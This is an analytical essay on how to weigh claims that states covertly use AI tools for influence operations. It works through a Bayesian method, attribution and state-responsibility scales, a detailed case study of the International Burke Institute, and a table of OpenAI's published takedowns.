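# Judging claims that a state is covertly using AI for influence operations

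## What the claims are about and who makes them

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to change what an audience thinks or does, and it is covert when it hides who is behind it. States ran covert operations through forged letters and planted newspaper stories long before chatbots existed. Language models and image generators have since made text and images easier to produce. Governments, AI companies, social platforms, researchers and journalists now regularly announce that some state is secretly using these tools to sway opinion. They usually publish only part of their evidence, so readers have to decide how much to believe.

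One such announcement is OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published on 10 June 2026 (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had banned a cluster of accounts that "likely originated in China". Their users had asked for short comments and images blaming AI data centres for Americans' electricity bills, and a set of probably fake accounts had posted the results on X. OpenAI wrote that the users probably belonged to a team that ran social media accounts for a private technology firm in China, and that the firm's clients were provincial-level government bodies.

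It seems safe to believe that OpenAI banned the accounts and that their users typed roughly what it reports, since the company holds the logs. The Chinese origin is an inference, supported by the fact that the users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, hid their location with VPNs and spent part of their time composing insults for Chinese dissidents. Identifying the employer and its government clients takes a larger inference, and OpenAI published no prompt or document that names either. It found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully. Yet OpenAI's own title uses "PRC-linked" without "likely", and the headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) keeps "OpenAI says" but drops the rest of the hedging.

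### What counts as a covert operation

Definitions of an influence operation vary. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by a Ukrainian government centre and a NATO-accredited one, defines it as coordinated activity that shapes a target audience's perceptions or behaviour to the influencer's benefit. That definition is broad enough that it would include a tourism advertisement. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) limits the term to deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics that conceal the actors' true identity or intentions. Concealed identity is a better test than concealed intentions because it is easier to check, and because nearly every persuader keeps some intentions private.

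That test does not depend on whether the content is false or which state is involved. The data-centre accounts, for example, often posted links to legitimate news stories about electricity auctions. A democracy's defence ministry that runs accounts under invented names meets the test just as Russia's would.

A broadcaster that a government openly funds and runs may mislead its audience, but it is not covert, because the audience can find out who is speaking. In McCourt School's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, the propaganda researchers Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein argue that well-resourced states now combine broadcasters and diplomats' accounts with networks of fake personas in single campaigns. Jessica Brandt, who once directed the US government's centre on foreign malign influence, recalls a borderline case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence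 Campaigns New Credibility*: in 2024 Russia funnelled payments to prominent right-leaning American influencers. The influencers spoke under their own names, but the hidden payments were enough to make the arrangement covert. State propagandists also use AI for work that has little to do with covert persuasion. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) notes that Iranian propagandists used Claude, Anthropic's model, to draft influence doctrine and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral.

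Sincere citizens are harder to tell apart from covert accounts, because operators deliberately adopt views that people already hold. Most Americans who blame data centres for their bills, for example, formed that view by reading their bills. In October 2026, after Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex, a wave of posts on X claimed without good evidence that accounts in communities around Germany's AfD, Trump's supporters and Britain's Reform UK had fallen silent, and so must have been Russian bots. Six of the posts drew 6.3 million views. The network-analysis company Graphika checked the posts against its own data in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*. AfD-related accounts had published 40,365 posts on the Sunday in question, 4% fewer than the 42,040 a week earlier, and the count had previously varied by as much as 38% from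 one Sunday to another. The chart that most people cited measured traffic from Yandex's search crawler and contained no social media accounts. Graphika's check removes the evidence that the accounts were bots, but it does not prove that all of them are sincere, since a bot can run from a server elsewhere.

An operator is a person who runs the accounts, sites or tools in an influence operation, but doesn't necessarily work for a state. In *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), for example, OpenAI traced an operation to Russia and thought it was consistent with the work of a marketing firm.

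Attribution is a judgment about who is responsible for an operation, and it can be more or less specific. Smith and colleagues distinguish attributions that identify only a territory from those that identify an organisation, a tie between that organisation and a government, or the individuals who did the work and the authority they did it under. In its June announcement, OpenAI said it could not establish the precise affiliation of the operators behind a second cluster, whose users made cartoons about US tariffs.

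In a takedown, a platform or an AI company removes an operation's accounts, usually with a public report. *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB, reports that X removed the first posts of videos attacking two Democratic Senate candidates and suspended the users for breaking its rules. A company can enforce its rules without deciding who was behind an account, so a takedown alone is weak evidence of state involvement.

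### Who can see what

Smith and colleagues sort evidence by who has access to it. Anyone can see open sources, such as public posts and website registration records. Only a company can see proprietary sources, such as a platform's login data. Only a government can see classified sources, chiefly intercepted communications and informants' reports. Few organisations have all three, and most public attributions rest on open and proprietary sources.

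Intelligence agencies are the best placed to learn who gave an order. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that, according to classified US assessments, the Kremlin had authorised a new online campaign. Outsiders could not have established this from posts on X and cannot check it. The finding also reached NV's readers third-hand, through officials and then another newspaper. A month later two members of Congress described a classified report to Politico, and Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026) passed on their account that Moscow was using AI tools to discredit candidates. Both lawmakers are Democrats, as were the candidates under attack, so they have a reason to speak up, but that doesn't suggest they invented the account. Agencies may also keep quiet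 about what they know to protect a source, so a government's silence is weak evidence that nothing happened.

AI companies see what users type and upload, sometimes including the operators' own work reports, but little else. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work, so each developer may see only part of it. Many individual requests are also ambiguous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of prompts, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign to promote the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank in Israel. ChatGPT had written social media posts for the campaign but not the articles on the institute's website. A few real people in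 Israel seemed to represent the institute, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

Companies also have interests. The June announcement concerned criticism of data centres, on which OpenAI depends, and false rumours about how OpenAI handles user data. OpenAI's stated mission in this work is to disrupt "authoritarian regimes and their proxies". An investigator with that brief will find few operations by democracies, even if there are many.

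Social platforms hold the login data and can compare new accounts with those they removed in earlier takedowns. They do not see prompts, so they usually have to guess whether AI wrote a post. Research groups work mostly from open sources, which platforms narrowed in 2024 and 2025 by restricting outside access to their data, but readers can retrace some of their steps. Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* (September 2026) assessed "with high confidence" that two known Russia-aligned outfits had produced a batch of election smears, based on features of the posts and videos and the way they spread. "Russia-aligned" is a weaker claim than "Russian state". Graphika also sells monitoring services, so it benefits commercially when there is a lot to monitor.

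Journalists can check claims by speaking to the people involved. After OpenAI exposed the Burke Institute, reporters for Fortune (2026) contacted people whom its website listed as authors and found one who did not know the site was using her name. Others on the list had died before the institute existed. Archived copies of the site showed nothing published before October 2025, although it had been registered that February. The institute rejected the suggestion that it was not a legitimate think tank. Such reporting can show that an organization is a front without showing who built it.

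Leakers can supply contracts, budgets and client names that outsiders don't normally see. Readers then have to ask whether the documents are genuine, who selected them, and whether a contractor exaggerated its reach to please a customer.

### How far an operation spread

Claims about who ran an operation often come with claims about how much it mattered. The usual measure is Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020), which sorts operations into six categories by how far they spread beyond their starting point. In October 2026, OpenAI rated operations in the upper half of a six-point scale for the first time, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The two operations, one Russian and one Iranian, used fake journalists and a fake think tank between them. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reported their scores as 4 and 5.

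| Category | What puts an operation there | A case OpenAI rated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | The tariff cartoons (June) |
| Two | It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms | – |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms | The Burke Institute (August), at the lower end |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | One of the two "false front" cases (October) |
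| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | The other "false front" case (October) |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it contains a call for violence | – |

The scale measures spread, which is observable, not persuasion. DiResta notes that it is still unclear whether these campaigns change public opinion at all. The top category mixes spread with other criteria, so a call for violence would qualify even if nobody read it. Raw view counts are a poor substitute for the scale because operators can fake them. Meduza cites a Bloomberg finding that clips from one Russian network gained up to 200,000 views in their first hour, then gained no more, and had almost no likes or reposts.

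A 2026 paper, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, makes the more basic objection that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral, but fits poorly when operators use AI personas to build relationships inside a community over time. False claims can also spread through chatbots. Brandt reports that Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated a false accusation against the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico one day after it started with a video that was probably made with AI. A chatbot's answer to one user is neither a post nor a news story, so it has no obvious place in the six categories.

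### How far evidence should move a belief

Suppose a reader has a rough idea of how often claims of some type turn out true, and then a new piece of evidence comes in. One rule of probability governs how far the belief should move. The starting figure is the prior probability: how probable the claim is before the reader counts the evidence at hand. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that the claim is true set against the chance that it is false:

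posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises the odds to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

Counting cases shows why it works. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are true, and the evidence turns up for 60% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, a ratio of 6. That gives 12 true claims and 8 false ones with the evidence, so 60% of the claims that have it are true. The share isn't higher because false claims were four times as common to begin with. A second, independent piece of evidence with a ratio of 3 would raise the odds to 18 to 4, or about 82%. Evidence that is more likely to turn up if the claim is false has a ratio below 1 and lowers the probability. A ratio of one sixth would reduce the original 20% to 4%.

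Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change our view, however vivid the evidence is, and the ratio depends on which explanations we compare. Prompts in Simplified Chinese are strong evidence against the data-centre posts coming from, say, a Russian team, but they barely help distinguish a Chinese firm with a government client from one working for itself, because both would write that way. The insults aimed at dissidents are better evidence of a government client, since a firm without one has little commercial reason to want them.

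Likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent. NV's summary of the New York Times story adds almost no evidence for someone who has read the original, because the summary would exist whether or not the officials were right. Most of these ratios can only be estimated roughly, but the rule is still useful because it makes the reader ask how probable the same evidence would be if the claim were false.

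### The order of work

Judging a claim takes eight steps, in this order:

1. Split the claim into parts that a reader can check separately.
2. Consult the record of exposed operations, which supplies a prior.
3. Weigh the evidence about who runs the operation, which may be technical, behavioural or contextual (digital and financial traces, patterns of conduct, or content and timing).
4. Weigh the evidence that the operators used AI, and work out what they used it for.
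5. Allow for what the source is withholding, and for why it might be.
6. Ask whether the fragments on view justify belief in a larger programme.
7. Compare the claim with its rivals, such as a private contractor with no state client or a crowd of sincere citizens.
8. State the result in standard words for probability, and rate separately how good the basis for it is.

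## Splitting a claim into parts that can be checked

A headline such as "Russia is using AI to manipulate Germany" contains at least six claims:

1. The activity is inauthentic and coordinated, meaning that accounts or websites pretend to be something they are not, and that someone directs them together.
2. The operators used AI.
3. Certain people ran the operation, such as a particular firm or a team in a particular city.
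4. Those people acted for the state.
5. The operation belongs to a larger programme.
6. It changed what the audience thought or did.

The claim could be split further. "Is using", for instance, implies that the operation is still running, whereas most public reports come out after a takedown. But people most often confuse these six parts with one another, and each needs its own evidence. OpenAI's logs can come close to settling whether operators used ChatGPT, but they rarely show who paid the operators. An intercepted order from a ministry could settle who was in charge, but not whether the posts persuaded anyone.

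### Multiplying along the chain

Suppose a reader looks into a claim about some network and thinks it 95% probable that the network is inauthentic and coordinated. If it is, the reader puts the chance that the operators used AI at 90%. If both of those hold, there is an 80% chance that the source has identified the right people. If it has, there is a 60% chance that they work for the state, and if they do, a 50% chance that the network is part of a larger programme. The probability that all five hold is the product:

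0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.21

Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 950 would concern real networks, and 855 of those networks would also have used AI. The source would have identified the right people in 684 of those 855 cases. Those people would work for the state in 410 cases, and would belong to a larger programme in 205 of those. The full claim would be true in only those 205 cases, because it is false if any part of it is false.

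Every part of a claim can be "likely" while the whole is unlikely. If "likely" means about 70%, the probabilities of five likely parts multiply to 17%. Five equally probable parts would each need to be about 87% probable for the whole to be more probable than not. The whole can never be more probable than its least probable part, so it saves time to look for that part first. In my example, the least probable part is the larger programme, followed by the state.

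The probabilities have to be conditional, as they are above. A reader who doubts that the state is involved will therefore also doubt that the network belongs to a state programme, and might give the programme claim only 25% when considering it alone. Multiplying by that 25% instead of the conditional 50% would count the same doubt twice and give an answer of 10%.

Often the question is only whether a state ran a covert network, which it could do without using AI or having bigger plans. Without those two parts, the example gives 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 46%, assuming that the use of AI has no bearing on the other parts. New evidence usually changes only some of the parts. If a signed contract made the state's role certain, the probability of the full claim would rise only from 21% to 34%, because the probability of a larger programme would still be 50%. The product also leaves out the effect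 on the audience. Investigators seldom measure this effect, and an operation can be real without it.

### How precisely a claim identifies anyone

Smith and colleagues distinguish four degrees of precision in claims about who ran an operation. The least precise, "actors based in country X", identifies only the territory. The second identifies individuals associated with an organisation, such as a foreign military, without establishing whether they were carrying out government policy. The third ties the organisation to a government, for example through a procurement contract. The fourth also establishes who did the work and under whose authority.

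Company reports often identify only the country where an operation originated, not who ran it. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) presents case studies of operations "originating from Russia, France, Spain, Bulgaria, Iran, Israel, and Ukraine". Many readers would conclude from this that the Russian or Iranian government runs fake accounts, but few would conclude the same about the Spanish government. Given the records of Russia and Iran, those readers may well be right, but their conclusion comes from what they already believed, not from Meta's wording.

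Two Israeli cases differ in how clearly they are tied to the government. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted an Israeli campaign, which it linked to a company rather than to the government, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI disrupts international influence operations using its AI tools* (2024). The Hanover Institute for Public Policy published more than 100 articles in its first month, and its funding is the best-documented part of the case. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that the American advertising firm Piro runs the institute and Israel pays for it, apparently to tilt chatbots' answers in Israel's favour. Responsible Statecraft puts Piro's payment from the Israeli government at $900,000, with the work subcontracted through the French conglomerate Havas Media. This funding establishes the tie to a government.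 Whether the institute is covert depends on what it tells visitors about its funder, and whether it has influenced chatbots is a separate question.

Outsiders usually need a leak to reach the most precise degree of attribution. *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe* (Blau, 2026) describes correspondence between Sofia Zakharova, a department head in Vladimir Putin's office, and the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow company that runs influence campaigns. The files contain names, budgets and a line of authority. Moving from one degree to the next takes a new kind of evidence. A thousand more prompts in Russian would make it more certain that the operators were Russian speakers, but wouldn't show that a state had hired them.

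### How far a state is responsible

"Acting for the state" also comes in degrees. The cyber-policy scholar Jason Healey devised a ten-step spectrum of state responsibility for cyberattacks. Its first two steps cover states that try to stop attacks from their territory, whether or not they succeed. Smith and colleagues ask what evidence each of the other eight would require for an influence operation.

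| Step | The state's role | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Knows about the operation and chooses not to act | Signs that officials knew of it; it may also suit the state's aims |
| Encouraged | Leaves control to outsiders but encourages them as a matter of policy | Officials endorse or repeat its stories, which match the state's political aims |
| Shaped | Leaves control to outsiders but gives some support | Informal contact with officials, such as shared events or board seats; stories that change when the official line changes |
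| Coordinated | Coordinates outsiders and helps them, often secretly | Contracts, shared information or technical help; signs of large resources, such as paid staff |
| Ordered | Has outsiders run the operation on its behalf | Proof of direct command, together with signs of substantial state money or technical support |
| Rogue-conducted | Has officials who run it without the government's approval | Proof that officials took part and that the government had not sanctioned it |
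| Executed, integrated | Controls it directly | Proof that government staff and resources were at work |

Companies, governments or the operators themselves hold most of this evidence for "coordinated" and the levels above it. The Hanover Institute's work is at least "coordinated", because there is a paid contract. Calling it "ordered" would require evidence that Israeli officials directed the work.

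The spectrum suits hacking better than speech. Healey holds states responsible for attacks from their territory even when they gave no support, which is reasonable if we expect every government to stop hackers. We don't similarly expect governments to stop people from spreading political messages. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They note that influence operations draw in unwitting participants, and that liberal democracies can regulate only a few kinds of speech, such as incitement, libel and foreign-owned media under sanctions. They add that a state may ignore an operation for innocent reasons, because it breaks no law or because hardly anyone has noticed it. By that standard every free country "ignores" many operations, so the label is not very informative.

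I think the evidence for "encouraged" and "shaped" is a bigger problem. Most of it consists of similarities between an operation's content and a government's line, but independent sympathisers would produce the same similarities. Politicians everywhere also repeat stories their supporters already like.

Smith and colleagues' own worked example shows how this can go wrong. They assessed a campaign of stories about Ukrainian corruption, with high confidence, as "state-shaped to state-coordinated" by Russia. The evidence of coordination among the channels and accounts is good. Telegram channels reposted identical content within one to three minutes, and in one incident 11 accounts left 19 nearly identical comments that matched templates from a channel called Digital Army of Russia. Their case for the state's role relied heavily on the match between the stories and Kremlin messaging. But they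 had classed incidents as pro-Kremlin partly because of that match, so it adds little evidence. They also had no contracts or payment records, which are the best evidence for "state-coordinated".

The objection doesn't affect the upper steps, since a contract or a payroll proves the same thing whether the work is hacking or posting. For "ignored", "encouraged" and "shaped", it is safer to describe what officials did, for example "ministers repeated the story", than to use the label.

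### The Burke Institute, link by link

OpenAI's August 2026 report on the International Burke Institute is a good test case. OpenAI was firm about some links and left others open, and journalists have since investigated the open ones.

**Inauthentic and coordinated.** OpenAI asserts this part most firmly, and outsiders can check much of it. Its investigators sampled 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. The institute's site credited one, taken from the Migration Policy Institute, to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry, and showed her photograph. One of the real authors is Kate Hooper. After OpenAI published its findings, the site changed the credit to Hooper (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*), so someone was still maintaining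 it. Some of the social media accounts openly carried the institute's name. Others looked like ordinary users who mostly posted its articles, and OpenAI called these "likely inauthentic".

Press inquiries further strengthened this link. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the expert list included at least three current and former Council on Foreign Relations experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. Šlerka's *International Burke Institute* (2026) reports that Radim Polčák, vice-rector of Masaryk University in Brno, learned he was on the list when a Czech newsroom contacted him. I think this link is more than 95% likely to hold.

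**AI use.** OpenAI has the logs and reports specific tasks. ChatGPT wrote promotional posts and replies for five platforms, wrote German-language posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), and made logos for a dozen Telegram channels. OpenAI's models did not write the site's articles or its country reports, although OpenAI cannot rule out that another company's model did. Some of the coverage claimed more. The subheading of Brandt's article says the operators used ChatGPT "to build" the institute, and Ynetnews' *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank* says they used it to draft articles.

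**Who ran it.** OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia". The users wrote their prompts in Russian, told ChatGPT to hide linguistic clues that they were Russian, and connected through VPNs, which people in Russia need because OpenAI blocks access from there. A Russian speaker in Tel Aviv could have done the first two, but would have had less reason to use a VPN. OpenAI uses the words "very likely" only once, and elsewhere in the same text refers to "ChatGPT users in Russia" without qualification. It names no person or firm, so it attributes the accounts only to a territory.

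The people who typed the prompts may also not be the people who set up the institute. OpenAI said real people in Israel "may also have represented" the institute in article submissions and at conferences, but left their role open. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article leaves out the "may". Ynetnews, despite its mistake about the articles, handles this point well. It notes that a Russian campaign promoted the institute, which does not prove that Moscow created and controlled it.

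**Acting for the state.** OpenAI leaves this open and names no state body. The institute's main product is a "sovereignty index" that ranks Russia fourth in the world, and the institute's reports attack governments that oppose Russia's war in Ukraine. A state contractor would produce such work, but a patriotic businessman might too. The slant is also easy to exaggerate. For example, Ynetnews lists the United States among the countries with lower scores, but the index ranks it first.

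**A larger programme.** OpenAI connected the accounts to the dozen Telegram channels, which were aimed at Germany, the US, France, Poland and Türkiye. One user repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels' activity in Russian, as someone reporting to a manager might. OpenAI did not claim that any of this was part of a state programme.

**Effect.** OpenAI made only a modest claim about the operation's effect. Most posts drew few views, and the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, which is why the rating was a low Category Three. OpenAI presented no evidence that anyone changed their mind.

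The institute directed its denial at the French newspaper Le Monde, which had covered OpenAI's findings. In the passages that The Jerusalem Post quotes, the institute says it operates in Israel, publishes original research and keeps an open library "with full source attribution". Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes its further argument that third parties' use of its publications is not evidence of "cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose". This is a fair point about who controls the institute, since strangers can promote an organisation without its knowledge, and OpenAI had left that question open. But the argument does not explain the copied articles or the experts who had never heard of the institute, and the article credited to Howell shows that the attribution was not full. Brandt adds that the statement is unsigned and does not address UNICEF's denial, and that the institute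 names no founder or leader.

Reporters have found more evidence about the state's role. Israelinfo's *OpenAI вскрыла фальшивый «израильский институт», созданный в России* reports Le Monde's finding that the institute collected donations through an Israeli bank account also used by Dor Moriah, a registered association for Russian-speaking immigrants. Der Spiegel also found links between the two and, according to Ynetnews, reported that Dor Moriah has alleged ties to Russia's Foreign Ministry. The shared bank account is strong evidence that the two organisations are connected, but the alleged ties are much weaker evidence that the ministry was involved.

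The leaked SDA files, which Blau described three months before OpenAI's report, include a proposal for a research institute in Haifa with Israeli founders. It was meant to give Russian narratives a respectable source that journalists could cite, with a budget of about $125,000 for the first six months. Blau saw no indication in the documents that anyone had set it up. Šlerka obtained the full proposal, dated 28 December 2024 in its metadata. The Burke Institute's domain was registered less than two months later, on 22 February 2025. But Šlerka found no evidence that SDA runs the Burke Institute and no overlap in their technical infrastructure.

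Suppose that in August a reader thought the state was as likely as not to be involved. I'd guess that a leaked proposal this similar, and this close in time, is about four times as likely to exist if a state contractor was behind the institute as it is if no such contractor was. The ratio would be higher if SDA didn't already propose projects of this type. The proposal should therefore raise the reader's odds from even to 4 to 1, or 80%.

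Later reporting supports the same conclusion. ipress.ua's *Фальшивий аналітичний центр в Ізраїлі пов'язали з російською пропагандою* summarises a joint investigation by VSquare, Delfi Estonia and Shomrim that connects the institute to people linked to Russia's presidential administration. A journalist who had promoted the institute's work admitted to receiving cash for it, then tried to take back the admission. On 22 October, Lyndell and Aronov published *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (2026), an investigation of Kremlin-linked disinformation in Israel. The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026) reports that within hours the institute's website had replaced its country rankings with pictures of SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze, in boxer shorts. I give the pictures little weight as evidence, because a hacker who had just read the investigation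 could have posted them.

On this evidence, people in Russia almost certainly used ChatGPT in secret to promote a sham institute, and they or their partners were probably working for the Russian state. "Shaped" or "coordinated" seems about right on the spectrum. "Ordered" would need evidence that officials directed this particular institute's work.

### Questions to ask of any claim

| Link | Question to ask | Typical evidence | Common overstatement |
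|---|---|---|---|
| Inauthentic and coordinated | Who do the accounts pretend to be, and does anyone direct them together? | Copied articles, invented people, identical posts minutes apart | Calling people who share an opinion a network |
| AI use | Which tasks did the operators give to AI? | A company's logs of prompts and outputs | Calling an operation "AI-built" when AI wrote only its promotional posts |
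| Who ran it | Does the source identify a territory, an organisation or named people? | Login data, language, interviews with those involved | Assuming that everyone involved was in the country the accounts came from |
| Acting for the state | Which step of the spectrum does the evidence reach? | Contracts, payments, correspondence with officials | Turning "from Russia" into "the Kremlin" |
| A larger programme | What connects this operation to others, apart from resemblance? | Shared staff, servers or budgets; planning documents | Treating a proposal as proof that someone carried it out |
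| Effect | What did the audience do or believe differently? | Spread beyond the operation's own accounts; surveys | Offering views or followers as proof of persuasion |

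## What the record of exposed operations shows

The public record of covert influence operations consists of takedown reports, indictments, leaked files and journalists' investigations. It is the starting point for estimating how likely a claim is to be true before weighing the specific evidence for it. For operations that used AI, the longest series of cases comes from OpenAI, which has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's October 2025 count of "over 40 networks" was higher because it included scammers and hackers.

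### OpenAI's cases

The table lists 19 of the 30 operations. The other 11 date mostly from late 2024, early 2025 and February 2026. The first row draws on Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) and *OpenAI and Meta Push Back Against Covert Influence Ops*, and the other rows draw on OpenAI's reports and press coverage of them. Words in quotation marks are OpenAI's.

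| Operation and date of report | Claimed origin | Attribution | State body named as operator? | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five operations (May 2024) | Russia (two), China, Iran, Israel | The Israeli firm Stoic; Iran's International Union of Virtual Media | No | None above 2 |
| "Stop News" (October 2024 and 2025) | Russia | "consistent with an operation run by a marketing company" | No | 3, later cut to 2 |
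| "Sneer Review" (June 2025) | China, "likely" | No organisation | No; one user claimed to work for the Propaganda Department | Low 3, if the engagement was real |
| "High Five" (June 2025) | Philippines | Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company | No | 2 |
| "VAGue Focus" (June 2025) | China, "likely" | No organisation behind the fake companies | No | Low 2 |
| "Helgoland Bite" (June 2025) | Russia, apparently | No organisation | No | Upper 2 |
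| "Uncle Spam" (June 2025) | China | A network that Meta first reported in 2022 | No | 2 |
| STORM-2035 (June 2025) | Iran, "likely" | The operation that OpenAI disrupted in August 2024 | No | 1 |
| "Nine—emdash Line" (October 2025) | China | "potentially affiliated" with a covert operation | No | 2 |
| "Trolling Stone" (February 2026) | Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and others | A for-hire actor, for the Pakistani part | No | Low 4 |
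| "Data Center Bandwagon" (June 2026) | China, "likely" | Probably a private technology firm | No; provincial-level bodies as clients | No meaningful breakout |
| "Tech and Tariffs" (June 2026) | China | Precise affiliation unknown | No | 1 |
| Burke Institute (August 2026) | Russia, "very likely" | No organisation | No | Low 3 |
| "Dark Clark" (October 2026) | Russia | Possible links to a group called Politology | No | 5 |
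| "Bogus Bylines" (October 2026) | Iran | "consistent with a commercial actor" | No | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

As far as OpenAI could tell, 16 of the 19 operations came from Russia, China or Iran, but it named no ministry or agency as the operator of any of them. It came closest in a case outside the table, when it associated a user involved in China's "cyber special operations" with Chinese law enforcement.

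Companies for hire appear in at least six of the 19 operations: Stoic, Comm&Sense, and the firms that OpenAI suspected or identified behind "Stop News", "Trolling Stone", "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Bogus Bylines". The users behind "Stop News" praised Russia's Africa policy, but they also wrote advertisements for Russian companies, including ones for unlicensed online gambling. A firm that does both kinds of work has clients, but the client for the praise need not be a government.

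The "Trolling Stone" operation shows the risk of guessing the client from the language. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who mostly prompted in Russian and ran Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. Most of the content defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and a contractor in Pakistan helped post it. OpenAI did not suggest that any state was involved, though a reader who knew only about the Russian prompts and the fake news outlets would probably have suspected the Kremlin.

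OpenAI placed 13 of the 18 operations with a rating in Category Two or lower. Only one of the 13 operations rated before 2026 is now above Category Two, compared with four of the five rated in 2026. The missing operations from February 2026 might lower the 2026 share. OpenAI had also placed "Trolling Stone" in Category Four eight months before the two October cases, so it had already used the upper half of the scale once. The operations that scored highest got their material into real news outlets instead of relying on fake social media accounts.

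OpenAI assigns these ratings itself. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale, now works for the company and is the first-listed author of its June and October 2025 reports. He knows the scale well, but an outsider would be a better judge of whether OpenAI's cases matter. The company has, however, corrected a rating in public. It first put "Stop News" in Category Three, largely because the operation seemed to have formed "information partnerships" with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and open-source researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used technical flaws to add content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two.

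The "Sneer Review" network generated 220 comments about a video attacking a Pakistani activist. The video displayed 199 comments, so the network probably wrote most of the visible discussion. OpenAI said it would lower its rating of the operation if the video's likes and views also turned out to be fake.

### "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines"

"Dark Clark", which OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026, is named after a fake persona, Mia Clark. Its operators worked from Russia and targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unidentified superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them make campaign content with it.

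The operators seem to have used the persona to control the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Local researchers produced much of its material, and OpenAI concluded that they worked in good faith, without knowing their employers were Russian. The operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which drew fact-checks and official denials.

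The Category Five rating comes from an episode in Peru. The operators reported that in May 2026 they had posed as a regional education authority in Lima and got schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, who led a nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that the Peruvian outlet Extra had reported on one such event. A Polish news report on it then prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry to people who profess support for Bandera.

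The rating therefore reflects one politician's reaction to one story, and does not mean more people saw "Dark Clark" than saw the Category Three operations. Extra's report makes it very likely that the event happened. It is less certain that the fake email caused it, because OpenAI found that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. An operator's claim typed before the newspapers covered the event would be much better evidence than one typed afterwards.

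OpenAI did not attribute "Dark Clark" to a specific group. It said the evidence suggested connections to Politology, also known as La Compania, which press reports describe as a successor to the influence operations of the late Russian oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. Lautman's (2026) headline, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, goes a step further by naming Prigozhin's network, and she adds that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, now reportedly runs it. Her "possible" and "reportedly" are fair, but the two uncertainties compound. If there is a 70% chance that Politology ran "Dark Clark" and a 70% chance that the SVR runs Politology, the chance that the SVR was responsible is only about even.

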